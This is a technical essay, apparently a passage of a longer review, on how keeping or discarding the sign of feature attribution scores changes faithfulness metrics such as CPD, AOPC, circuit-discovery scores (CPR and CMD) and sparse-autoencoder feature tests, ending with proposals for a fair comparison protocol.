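Reporting the net change next to CPD requires almost no extra computation, because the test has already computed the first and last outputs. In the worked example, the net change in probability is 0.87 for magnitude order and 0.38 for the alternating order. The cumulative change is about the same size as the net change for magnitude order but 5.4 times as large for the alternating order, so most of the alternating order's score came from changes that cancelled out.

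A large gap can also arise without manipulation. The sequence +3.0, −2.9, +2.8, −2.7 follows the rule, but its cumulative change is 2.36 and its net change is 0.02, a much higher ratio than that of the order that broke the rule. The high CPD and near-zero comprehensiveness of integrated gradients on MIMIC-III could have the same cause. Rejecting every method with a large gap would bring back the sign-aligning bias.

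Comprehensiveness is also an imperfect figure to report alongside the score, because it averages signed drops over patients. A value near zero could mean that the probability barely changed for anyone, or that it fell for some patients and rose for others. Taking the absolute net change for each record before averaging would distinguish these cases.

Removing features in small groups lies between the two measures. If the example removes two features at a time, each +3 cancels against its −2 within the same step, and the alternating order drops to 0.38, while magnitude order stays at 0.87. The honest alternating sequence also drops, from 2.36 to 0.02. If the group size is known, a method can alternate whole groups. Removing two supporting features and then two opposing ones takes the log-odds from 2 to −4 to 0, for a total of 1.34, again higher than the correct ranking's score.

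## Does taking absolute values make the comparison fair?

Sorting every attribution by absolute value treats signed and unsigned methods alike, because signs then don't affect the removal order. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the comparison fair. Jang and colleagues think it does. They rank every method by magnitude and designed CPD and CPP to put both kinds of method "on an equal footing".

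Their position contains some tension. They criticise unsigned methods for leaving out direction, a practical flaw in their view because users typically want the features that support a prediction. But CPD doesn't measure whether a method identifies those features as supporting. If we reverse every sign in an attribution, so that supporting features appear to be opposing ones, its CPD stays the same.

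Madsen and colleagues report both signed and absolute variants but don't say whether taking absolute values makes the comparison fair. They expect signed methods to do better on their test because these methods can separate supporting words from opposing ones, and they write that comparing the two kinds "might not be fair because of this difference in capability". I think a test that depends on direction can fairly measure how much an explanation tells us about a prediction, but it is a poor way to find out which method detects influential words, because a method can score worse than another without having missed any.

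Shanklin and colleagues would reject a single answer for all cases. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that we can only check the accuracy of a definite claim, which a list of scores alone doesn't provide. Whoever chooses a test therefore has to justify it by the claim being made about the model and by how people will use the explanation. They don't discuss signed and unsigned methods specifically, but their framework helps identify what the disagreement is about.

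### Where the sign enters a metric

The framework, which they call the faithfulness functional, writes a metric as three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, meaning which altered inputs are compared with the original. The assessment $\ell$ determines which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

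Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, with the top features removed, and assesses it by the drop in output. AOPC assesses more comparisons in the same way. PGI adds noise to the top features and measures the size of the change in either direction. Infidelity uses the attribution to supply the predicted change for the assessment, not to choose the comparisons.

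The sign can matter in all three parts of a metric. The comparisons depend on whether scores are sorted by signed or absolute value, and the assessment depends on whether it credits only falls or also rises. The aggregation determines whether rises and falls cancel. Taking absolute values of the scores changes only the comparisons, so it can leave the parts of a metric mismatched. Because of this mismatch, the correct attribution for the film review had an AOPC of only −0.6 in magnitude order, compared with 3.8 in signed order. Taking absolute values before running AOPC treats every method the same way but penalises a correct answer. Absolute values make sense only with an assessment that also credits rises.

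CPD isn't among the eight metrics and doesn't fit the framework directly. Each of its steps compares two partly erased inputs, but an assessment in the framework can use only the outputs for the original input and one altered input. For a single output, we can make CPD fit by having each assessment record the position in the run and the output there, then having the aggregation add up the sizes of successive differences. CPD then ignores direction in the aggregation rather than in the assessment. Shanklin and colleagues accept that equivalent versions of a metric may divide the calculation differently.

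### A rejected applicant and an auditor

Suppose a bank has rejected a loan application and must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for this that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. The bank first groups related features into factors. It then computes Shapley values that divide the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The bank reports the factors with the largest contributions, so it uses signed order.

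Suppose the contributions are +3 for missed payments, +2 for high card balances, +1 for a short credit history and −4 for income. A notice with two reasons should name missed payments and card balances. If the factors were ranked by magnitude, it would name income first, although income helped the applicant. The notice couldn't show that income helped, because it lists factors without signs, and US rules don't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For this user, a method that can't separate income from the real reasons deserves a lower score.

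Even ranking factors by signed attribution isn't quite enough. If only one factor raised the predicted risk, a notice with two reasons would still include a factor that had no effect on the risk or lowered it. The bank also has to leave out factors whose attributions are zero or negative.

An attribution's zero point depends on the reference. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. An income at the 60th percentile could count against an applicant compared with that profile, but in their favour compared with someone who barely qualified. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which integrated gradients can give most features a different sign depending on whether the baseline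 is zero or the average.

Jang and colleagues' rule suits an auditor who wants to find every feature the model relies on, apart from the problems with saturation and alternating orders. Suppose the auditor is checking whether a credit model uses marital status, and marital status lowered this applicant's predicted risk. Signed order would put it near the bottom even if it was one of the strongest influences, whereas magnitude order would put it near the top. A metric that credits change in either direction would reward the magnitude order. The rule doesn't test whether the method got the direction right, which the auditor would probably want to know next.

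Madsen and colleagues let both users choose a column of results, but their approach serves the applicant better. For the signed scores, they rank words by signed attribution and use a test that gives a higher score when performance drops, which suits someone looking for reasons. For the absolute scores, they use the same test but rank words by magnitude. An unsigned method that finds only supporting words could therefore beat one that finds all the influential words, which is the opposite of what the auditor wants.

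Tying the metric to a use seems the best of the three positions, because the two users need different rankings of the same correct scores. However, a general benchmark has no particular user, and a developer could pick whichever use favours their own method. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the chosen specification with its justification, which lets others challenge the choice but doesn't stop developers from choosing in their own favour.

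Knowing what an attribution will be used for also doesn't settle every choice. In one example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Shanklin and colleagues find considerations on both sides and leave open which factors the notice should list. Whether to keep the sign is easier to decide, at least for these two users.

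### Removing a sign is easier than adding one

Converting a score of −5 to 5 requires no information about the model, but recovering the sign does, because a strength of 5 could belong to a supporting or an opposing feature. Almost every method can therefore be compared by magnitude, which is the best practical argument for using absolute values. The drawback is that signed methods get no credit for the signs that are discarded.

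An evaluator could instead use a removal test to add signs to an unsigned attribution. For the film review, suppose an unsigned method gives the correct strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 5. Removing each word by itself changes the output from 10 to 6, 8, 9 and 15, respectively. Only removing "boring" raises the output, so that word gets a minus sign. The method's AOPC then improves from −0.6 to 3.8.

All of that improvement comes from the removal test, which in this additive model would have given the full attribution on its own. The evaluator would be scoring a combination of two methods. The removal test also needs an extra model run for every feature, or 1,536 runs for one of the hospital records that Jang and colleagues used.

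The added signs can also be missing for redundant words, such as "great" and "superb", or misleading for words whose effect depends on other words, such as "boring" in "not boring". The sign also depends on the replacement value used in the test.

### Colour channels

A colour image usually has three numbers per pixel, so many attribution methods produce three scores for each pixel. A test that removes whole pixels needs one score per pixel. If a pixel's scores are +3, −3 and 0, adding them gives 0, but taking absolute values first gives 6. A second pixel with scores of +2, +1 and 0 gets 3 either way. Taking absolute values before adding therefore moves the first pixel from below the second in the ranking to above it.

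Adding the channel scores before taking the absolute value is correct if the scores are removal effects in an additive model and the test replaces the whole pixel, because the effects of the first pixel's channels then cancel and the output doesn't change. If the test replaces channels separately, it should rank them separately. The same problem arises when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces with opposite effects.

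Attribution software differs in whether and when it takes absolute values. Captum, a library of attribution methods, returns absolute gradients by default for saliency, and its *attribution algorithms* page says these can represent feature importance. Xplique and PyHealth also take absolute gradients, then keep the largest value across the channels. In an introductory notebook, *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb*, the evaluation library Quantus sums absolute values across the channels for saliency but signed values for integrated gradients.

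| Code | Steps | Result for (+3, −3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Xplique and PyHealth, saliency | absolute values, then maximum | 3 |
| Quantus tutorial, saliency | absolute values, then sum | 6 |
| Quantus tutorial, integrated gradients | sum with signs | 0 |

Here identical channel scores add up to 6 if the method is labelled saliency and 0 if it is labelled integrated gradients, although the two methods' real scores for a pixel would differ anyway. Anyone who reuses the tutorial's code to compare the methods would compare unsigned saliency with signed integrated gradients. Taking absolute values afterwards wouldn't treat the methods equally, because positive and negative channel scores in integrated gradients would already have cancelled. A later Quantus tutorial makes taking absolute values for saliency an optional step before adding the channels.

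### Scaling and ties

Min-max scaling, which moves the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, causes a different problem. It turns (−4, 0, 2) into (0, 0.67, 1). The signed order stays the same, but the old zero is now 0.67, and taking absolute values afterwards changes nothing. A test meant to rank by magnitude would remove the feature that scored 2 first, then the irrelevant feature that scored 0, and finally the strongest feature, which scored −4. CPP would remove that strongest feature first, as if it were the weakest.

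Dividing the scores (−4, 0, 2) by their largest absolute value keeps zero in place and gives (−1, 0, 0.5). Scaling the positive and negative scores separately also keeps zero in place, but it gives (−1, 0, 1), which wrongly ties the features with scores −4 and 2 in absolute value.

Some methods' scores have no useful zero. RISE's pixel scores, for example, are average probabilities and never negative, so taking absolute values doesn't change their order. An evaluator who takes absolute values of every method's scores would therefore rank pixels by signed score for RISE but by magnitude for integrated gradients. Subtracting the overall average from the RISE scores first would give them a rough zero point.

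A ReLU sets the score of every opposing feature to zero, which ties it with the irrelevant features. Suppose an input has 100 features, of which 10 support the prediction, 10 oppose it and 80 are irrelevant. After a ReLU, 90 features tie at zero. A test that removes the top 20 features removes the 10 supporting ones and 10 of the tied ones. If it breaks ties at random, it removes 1.1 opposing features on average. If it keeps tied features in their original order, it could remove anywhere from none to all 10 of the opposing features, depending on their positions in the input.

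Shanklin and colleagues assume that a fixed rule breaks ties. This makes results reproducible, but the rule can still favour one method. In a time series, for example, keeping tied readings in their original order might remove the earliest ones first. Learned masks create the same problem when they set many features to exactly zero.

These ties don't matter to the rejected applicant as long as the notice lists no more reasons than there are positive scores. The auditor also needs the negative scores, which the ReLU has set to zero and which taking absolute values afterwards cannot recover. An evaluator therefore needs the scores from before any ReLU or scaling.

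### Settings and what papers report

The evaluation software can also change the order. According to the Quantus documentation, the Pixel-Flipping metric removes pixels in descending order of score and keeps the signs by default. The usage example on the same page takes the absolute values of saliency scores, which has no effect if the scores are already absolute. With integrated gradients, the default ranks pixels by signed score, while the example's setting ranks them by magnitude.

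Metrics with similar names may treat signs differently. An old release page for Quantus on PyPI, the Python package index, lists two metrics called "Monotonicity Metric". One uses absolute attribution values, while the description of the other mentions a sorted attribution vector but doesn't specify whether the sorting keeps the signs.

Descriptions in papers can be just as ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey define comprehensiveness as removing the top features "by attribution magnitude", whereas Shanklin and colleagues use the features with the highest attribution values. "Magnitude" may be a loose word for "score" here, but someone who followed both definitions literally would remove different features. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist would help, because authors who follow it state whether they took absolute values of attributions, or normalised, clipped or aggregated them, before showing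 them. The same information matters for any scores used in a ranking test.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, provide many of these details. They compare ordinary gradients with "pullbacks", a modified signal that they send backward through an image network, on 1,000 images. They switch off Quantus's default channel reduction and describe how each metric uses the scores:

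| Metric | Attribution scores | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | signed | signed |
| Monotonicity Correlation | absolute | squared |
| Faithfulness Correlation | absolute | signed |

The first two metrics compare signed scores with signed changes, or absolute scores with the size of changes. The third mixes the two by correlating the sum of absolute scores in an image patch with the signed drop in output after replacing that patch. A patch that strongly opposes the prediction then has a high total but a negative drop.

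In the film review, removing one word at a time gives drops of 4, 2, 1 and −5. The correct signed scores correlate perfectly with these drops, but their absolute values have a correlation of −0.47 with them. Taking absolute values therefore makes a correct attribution do worse than random scores would on average.

Taking absolute values in Faithfulness Correlation might contribute to the mixed results that Satkiewicz and colleagues report. Pullbacks beat gradients on infidelity in all 12 of their matched comparisons, but not always on Faithfulness Correlation. For one pair of methods that average over noisy copies of the image and the network, pullbacks improved infidelity on ResNet-50 from 58.5 to 10.1 but worsened Faithfulness Correlation from 0.344 to 0.306. The two metrics also alter the images differently, so discarding the sign may not be the cause. Rerunning Faithfulness Correlation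 with signed scores would separate the two explanations.

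## How does sign affect rankings of components inside a model?

Attribution methods can also score the internal parts of a model by how much each component, or each connection between two components, contributed to an output. A ranking test then keeps or removes those parts instead of words or readings. Some parts of a language model lower the score of the model's own answer. For example, GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", even though some of its components lower the score of "Mary".

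### Circuits and their edges

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process it at each position. An edge links a component to a later one that receives its output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that recovers much of the model's performance on one task.

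To measure an edge's effect, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives the later component the value that the edge would carry on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with different names. Large models have billions of edges, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from one gradient computation:

$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}$$

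Here $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the earlier component's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, $h_j$ is the later component's input, and $z$ is the output being explained. A positive score means the edge supports the answer. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does.

### One benchmark, two orders

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, compares methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give its definition of a circuit's faithfulness:

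$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The quantity $m$ is the gap in logits between the right answer and the counterfactual one, for the circuit $C$, the full model $N$ or the empty circuit $\varnothing$. Every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value. Two scores then cover all circuit sizes, where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

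The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so zero is best. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) reports that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

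Suppose six edges have additive effects of +9, +6, +4, +2, −3 and −8 on the logit gap. The full model has a gap of 10 and the empty circuit has a gap of 0.

| Edges kept | $f$, signed order | $f$, magnitude order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With only the four positive edges, the right answer leads by 21 points, more than twice its lead in the full model. This circuit is better than the model at getting right answers but describes the model poorly, because anyone who studied it would overestimate the model's confidence and miss the −8 edge. Across the six sizes, $f$ averages 1.53 in signed order and 0.77 in magnitude order, and its average distance from 1 is 0.57 and 0.27, respectively.

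The gap can be far wider in real models. For the task with Mary and John, Arad and colleagues list a version of EAP-IG with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters. Both scores use the same method, but the edges are sorted by signed score for the CPR and by magnitude for the CMD. The average of $|1-f|$ is at least the distance between 1 and the average of $f$, so signed order would have a CMD of at least 2.20, compared with 0.69 for a random ranking. By the same reasoning, magnitude order would have a CPR within 0.04 of 1.

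Large circuits account for most of this. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. The circuit with half the edges therefore gets 40% of the weight, while all the circuits with 5% or fewer together get about 7%. At roughly half the edges, a circuit built in signed order might also contain most of the supporting edges and few of the opposing ones.

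### Is magnitude order right for CMD?

Magnitude order is a reasonable choice for CMD but not always the best one. In an additive model, the distance depends only on the effects $c_i$ of the edges that the circuit leaves out:

$$1 - f(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \notin C} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

In the example, the +6 and +4 edges form a circuit with a gap of 10. Its distance from the full model is zero, although it lacks the two strongest edges, because the four missing effects (+9, +2, −3 and −8) sum to zero. Ranking by magnitude leaves out the weakest edges, which limits how far the sum of the missing effects can be from zero but doesn't minimise that distance.

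Edin and colleagues object to CMD for a different reason, because it penalises methods for correctly identifying negative components. A method that identifies a strong negative edge has to add it early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness, from 0.9 to 0.1 in the example. The complaint is fair for small circuits, but adding the negative edges last gives an even worse score in the example, 0.57 against 0.27.

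GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass backward through the network so that components that can substitute for one another don't all look unimportant. Across 11 model-task pairs, its average CPR is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for a version of EAP-IG, the best older method in the full comparison. Both methods average 0.07 on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive edges from negative ones, which would help only when edges are ranked in signed order. They may be right, but on six of the 11 pairs both methods already have a CMD of 0.05 or less, which leaves little room for improvement. On the other five, GIM is better on two and worse on three. Comparing the signs of GIM's scores with the measured effects of individual edges would test the suggestion directly.

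Some papers use only one of the two conventions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD in its benchmark comparison, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) builds circuits from roughly the edges with the highest absolute scores. Neither choice rewards a method for getting the signs right.

The sign of an edge also matters less if the test doesn't confine the circuit to the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, which can bring back negative edges that a signed ranking excluded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and found that circuits with different edges did the same computation. So if signed and magnitude rankings select different edges, the mechanisms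 aren't necessarily different.

### Mixing positive edges with strong ones

Nikankin and colleagues argue that magnitude order can put too many negative edges into a circuit. Their remedy has two steps:

1. Fill a set share of the circuit, which they call the positive-negative ratio, with the edges that have the highest signed scores.
2. Fill the rest with the strongest remaining edges of either sign.

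With a share of 0.6, rounded up, the six-edge example changes only at size two, where +6 replaces −8. This lowers the average distance from 0.27 to 0.20.

For their main CMD results, they combine the ratio with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges of a circuit together. The benchmark's greedy procedure instead adds edges as it works backward from the output. The table gives CMD, so lower is better. The last two columns come from an ablation on the validation data, which they also used to choose the ratio.

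| Task and model | Test, greedy | Test, programme + ratio | Validation, programme alone | Validation, programme + ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 0.0370 | 0.0370 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 0.0646 | 0.0590 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 0.1348 | 0.1348 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 0.1253 | 0.1047 |
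| Science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 |

The combination beats the greedy baseline on four of the six tests, by less than 5% each time. Adding the ratio to the programme had made a difference on the validation data only in the other two cases, where the combination lost on the test data. The test results therefore give no real evidence that mixing by sign helped.

The ratio looks better without the programme. On the validation data it cut GPT-2's CMD from 0.0411 to 0.0221, but it improved only three of the six cases and was tuned on the same data. Oddly, requiring at least 60% positive edges gives exactly the same CMD as requiring none, while requiring 30% often gives a different one. The weaker requirement should have less effect, and Nikankin and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

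The shared task's private test data doesn't settle the matter. The team's entry there also used a third technique, and its CMD was lower than that of the EAP-IG version above on three pairs of model and task, equal on three and higher on three. The largest difference went against it, 0.45 to 0.14 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues nevertheless call its CMD scores especially strong and suggest that the mixture of edges may have a regularising effect. (Arad and Belinkov are authors of both papers.)

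There is better evidence for the third technique, which checks whether a sign is reliable. When Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data, the score changed sign between samples for 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on the names task and 6.5% of Qwen-2.5's on multiple choice. They therefore resample the data ten times and keep an edge only if the 95% confidence interval for its score excludes zero. On the validation data, this raised CPR in all six cases (for GPT-2, from 2.93 to 3.19) but made CMD worse in four (for Qwen-2.5 on names, from 0.025 to 0.285). Reliable signs help most where the ranking depends on them, but discarding doubtful edges can remove parts that the full model relies on.

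### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, hoping that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Attribution can then rank these features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested such rankings on 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, using film-review sentences from SST-2.

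Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features. One probe is linear and the other is a neural network with one hidden layer. They used the attribution methods to explain the probes' outputs. To test whether the scores are informative about GPT-2 itself, they then changed one feature at a time, either by setting it to zero (ablation) or by adding to it (steering), and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

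They score magnitude agreement and direction agreement separately, both as rank correlations. Magnitude agreement compares the absolute score with the size of the effect, and direction agreement compares the signed score with the signed effect. For ablation, they first reverse the sign of the effect, because removing a supporting feature should lower the output, whereas adding to it should raise the output. Without the reversal, a perfect attribution would get a direction agreement of −1.

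The main comparison covers the 116 features that are active often enough and have a nonzero weight in the linear probe. It uses steering at the last token. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Scores | Magnitude agreement | Direction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
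| Linear | probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural | gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | size of the input weights (unsigned) | −0.011 | – |

The three attribution methods share a row for the linear probe because they are mathematically identical there. With the neural probe, their rankings agree with each other (0.42 to 0.80) much more than with the measured effects. SHAP captures some of a feature's strength but none of its direction, while the plain weight captures some of the direction but none of the strength.

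Averaging probably explains much of this. The SHAP scores in the table are signed averages over the evaluation sentences, and for the linear probe the average for feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ the feature's average activity in 2,000 evaluation sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection, so the two averages differ mainly by chance, and the sign of $\Phi_j$ is close to a coin toss. Its size still carries information, since a feature with a large weight and variable activity tends to get a larger $\Phi_j$. Steering, by contrast, adds a positive amount to the feature and so moves the linear probe in the direction of $w_j$, which is why the plain weight has a better chance of getting the direction right.

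Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. In an ablation test on 100 sentences, restricted to the features active in each sentence, single-sentence SHAP had a direction agreement of 0.144 with the linear probe, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. With the neural probe, the figures were 0.094 and −0.438. Much of the gap comes from the averaged scores' negative agreement, and because all 100 sentences share the same averages, signs that were wrong by chance would lower that agreement repeatedly. The single-sentence scores had no advantage on magnitude with the linear probe (0.202 against 0.285) and were clearly worse with the neural probe (0.077 against 0.371). Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that magnitude and direction need separate evaluation.

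Direction agreement still depends on more than signs. If three effects are 1, 2 and 3 and their scores are 3, 2 and 1, every sign is right, yet the rank correlation is −1. The mismatch between the probe and GPT-2 is another reason for caution. If they use a feature differently, an attribution could explain the probe perfectly and still fail to predict GPT-2's behaviour.

The choice of features to test can also bias the comparison. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against testing only the features with the largest absolute SHAP scores. This selection narrows the range of SHAP's scores without directly restricting the other methods' scores, which should lower SHAP's correlation relative to theirs. In their own data, however, SHAP's magnitude agreement was higher on its top 20 features than on all 116, at 0.356 against 0.241 for the linear probe and 0.471 against 0.210 for the neural one (with steering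 at every token).

Samples of 20 features are too small to show whether the bias is real. With the neural probe, SHAP's magnitude agreement was −0.298 in one random draw of 20 features but averaged 0.189 over ten draws.

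## What should a fair comparison protocol contain?

Some published tests examine both ends of a ranking or test positive and negative scores separately. They handle sign differently, and their weaknesses help show what a protocol must specify.

### Existing designs

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, remove the patches of an image twice, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. Their score, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the average output of the bottom-first run minus that of the top-first run:

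$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[s(x^{\setminus \text{bottom } k}) - s(x^{\setminus \text{top } k})\right]$$

A high score is good, because the output should stay high after removing the lowest-ranked patches and fall quickly after removing the highest-ranked ones. A random order scores zero on average.

SRG combines top-first and bottom-first removal because each run alone gave contradictory results. One comparison of three methods filled the gaps either from another training photo or with a diffusion model, and removed patches from either end of the ranking. Integrated gradients came first in two of the four combinations and last in the other two. Across 40 setups with different networks, patch sizes and replacement values, top-first removal produced 17 different rankings of the methods, bottom-first removal produced 23, and SRG produced only 7.

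SRG doesn't solve the problem of the sign, though, because the lowest-ranked features are irrelevant under an unsigned method but are the strongest opposing features under a signed one. Removing those opposing features raises the output and improves the signed method's score. On the film review, the correct signed scores get an SRG of 11.8 − 6.2 = 5.6, while the correct strengths without signs get 7.4 − 10.6 = −3.2, which is worse than random.

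*TimeSliver* tests positive and negative scores separately. For positive scores, it uses its retraining test, which keeps only the top-ranked time points. For negative scores, it masks the 2% or 5% of time points with the most negative scores and measures how much the logit of the predicted class rises. On sleep recordings, masking 5% of time points by TimeSliver's own scores raised the logit by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.17 for integrated gradients. Masking random points lowered it by 0.15.

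On the other two real datasets, no method raised the logit by more than 0.02. *TimeSliver* takes this to mean that most of those inputs contain no opposing points. That may be right, or every method may have failed to find them. A search for the order that raises the logit most would help distinguish the two.

Two details weaken the comparison. The negative test includes attention tracing, which scores time points by a network's attention weights. Those weights are never negative, so the result can't show whether attention tracing is good at finding opposing time points. Most of the attributions also come from a single convolutional network, while the tests average over four networks. A method could therefore score worse because it accurately describes the network it was applied to.

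*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) likewise treats minimizing and maximizing the area under the removal curve as separate tasks. It notes that adding features back passes through the same inputs in reverse order. A removal task and an insertion task can therefore be the same test, in which case winning both counts as only one win.

Other tests use only positive scores, as the first half of the *TimeSliver* evaluation does. These tests can include positive-only methods such as Grad-CAM on equal terms. But they ignore a signed method's negative scores, and an unsigned method can still perform worse because it gives a strong opposing feature a positive score.

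### Start with the question

A comparison should first state whether it is about support, opposition or influence, because a different removal order is right for each. Support means raising the explained output, opposition means lowering it, and influence means changing it in either direction. Each question then gets its own test:

| Question | Remove first | Measure (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
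| Support | most positive scores | average drop from the original output |
| Opposition | most negative scores | average rise from the original output |
| Influence | largest absolute scores | cumulative change averaged over every cutoff (AUPD) |

The support test should remove only features with positive scores, and the opposition test only features with negative scores. If the opposition test allows four removals but a method gives only two features negative scores, the output after the second removal should also be used for the third and fourth steps. Otherwise the test would remove features that the method never identified as opposing.

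The influence test uses AUPD instead of plain CPD so that the order within the removed features affects the score. It also needs the precautions against alternating orders, mainly using log-odds as the output and reporting the net change alongside the cumulative change.

How many features to remove depends on who will use the explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list with no false positives, since acting on a listed feature should change the decision. The scientist may accept some false positives, which domain knowledge can weed out, to avoid missing a discovery. A test for the applicant should probably stop after a few features, while a test for the scientist should go much further down the ranking.

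### Decide which methods can enter

An unsigned method belongs only in the influence test, because its scores don't distinguish supporting features from opposing ones. An evaluator could easily include one in the support test by accident. Subhash and colleagues note that some methods give only non-negative weights, yet they define one ranking for all methods, from the largest weight to the smallest. Software that follows this definition would treat every opposing feature that an unsigned method scores highly as a supporting one.

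A fair protocol should choose which methods enter a test based more on what their scores are meant to measure than on whether any scores are negative. RISE can enter the support test because its averages rank opposing pixels last. A mask can also enter if it was trained to lower the class score.

If an evaluator wants to include every method in all three tests, the same procedure should supply signs for every method. The simplest procedure takes each feature's sign from the effect of removing that feature alone, as with "boring" in the film review. Signed methods must be tested both with these measured signs and with their own. If only the unsigned methods received measured signs, they could beat a signed method just because the measured signs were better than the ones it computed.

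The same table should then include leave-one-out, because it supplies the signs. If leave-one-out's own scores do as well as the other methods' magnitudes combined with its signs, those magnitudes add little.

Every signed method should also appear twice in each test, once in signed order and once in magnitude order. Blücher and colleagues did this for two methods, using SRG with 25 patches per image:

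| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Input times gradient | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Saliency (gradient size) | – | 0.25 |

Input times gradient trails saliency by 0.20 with signed scores but by only 0.06 with absolute scores. Reporting only the signed result would have made input times gradient look nearly useless.

The cause could be unreliable signs, as it probably was in the text experiments of Madsen and colleagues, or the way the scores were combined. Blücher and colleagues average pixel scores within each patch, so positive and negative scores in the same patch cancel unless the evaluator takes absolute values first. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could average the signed scores, take the absolute values of the patch averages and run the test again.

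### Fix the settings before looking at results

The target class should be the one the model predicted for the intact input, and it should stay the same throughout. The attributions and the test should use the same network and the same output, preferably log-odds. The evaluator should break ties by repeated shuffling.

The protocol should also fix the number of features removed at each step and, for images, the patch size. Blücher and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by removing patches at random and recording the average probability of the original class. This average typically varied by 0.19 with the replacement value, 0.07 with the number of patches, 0.06 with the network and 0.04 with the shape of the patches. No attribution method was involved, so the variation comes entirely from the test.

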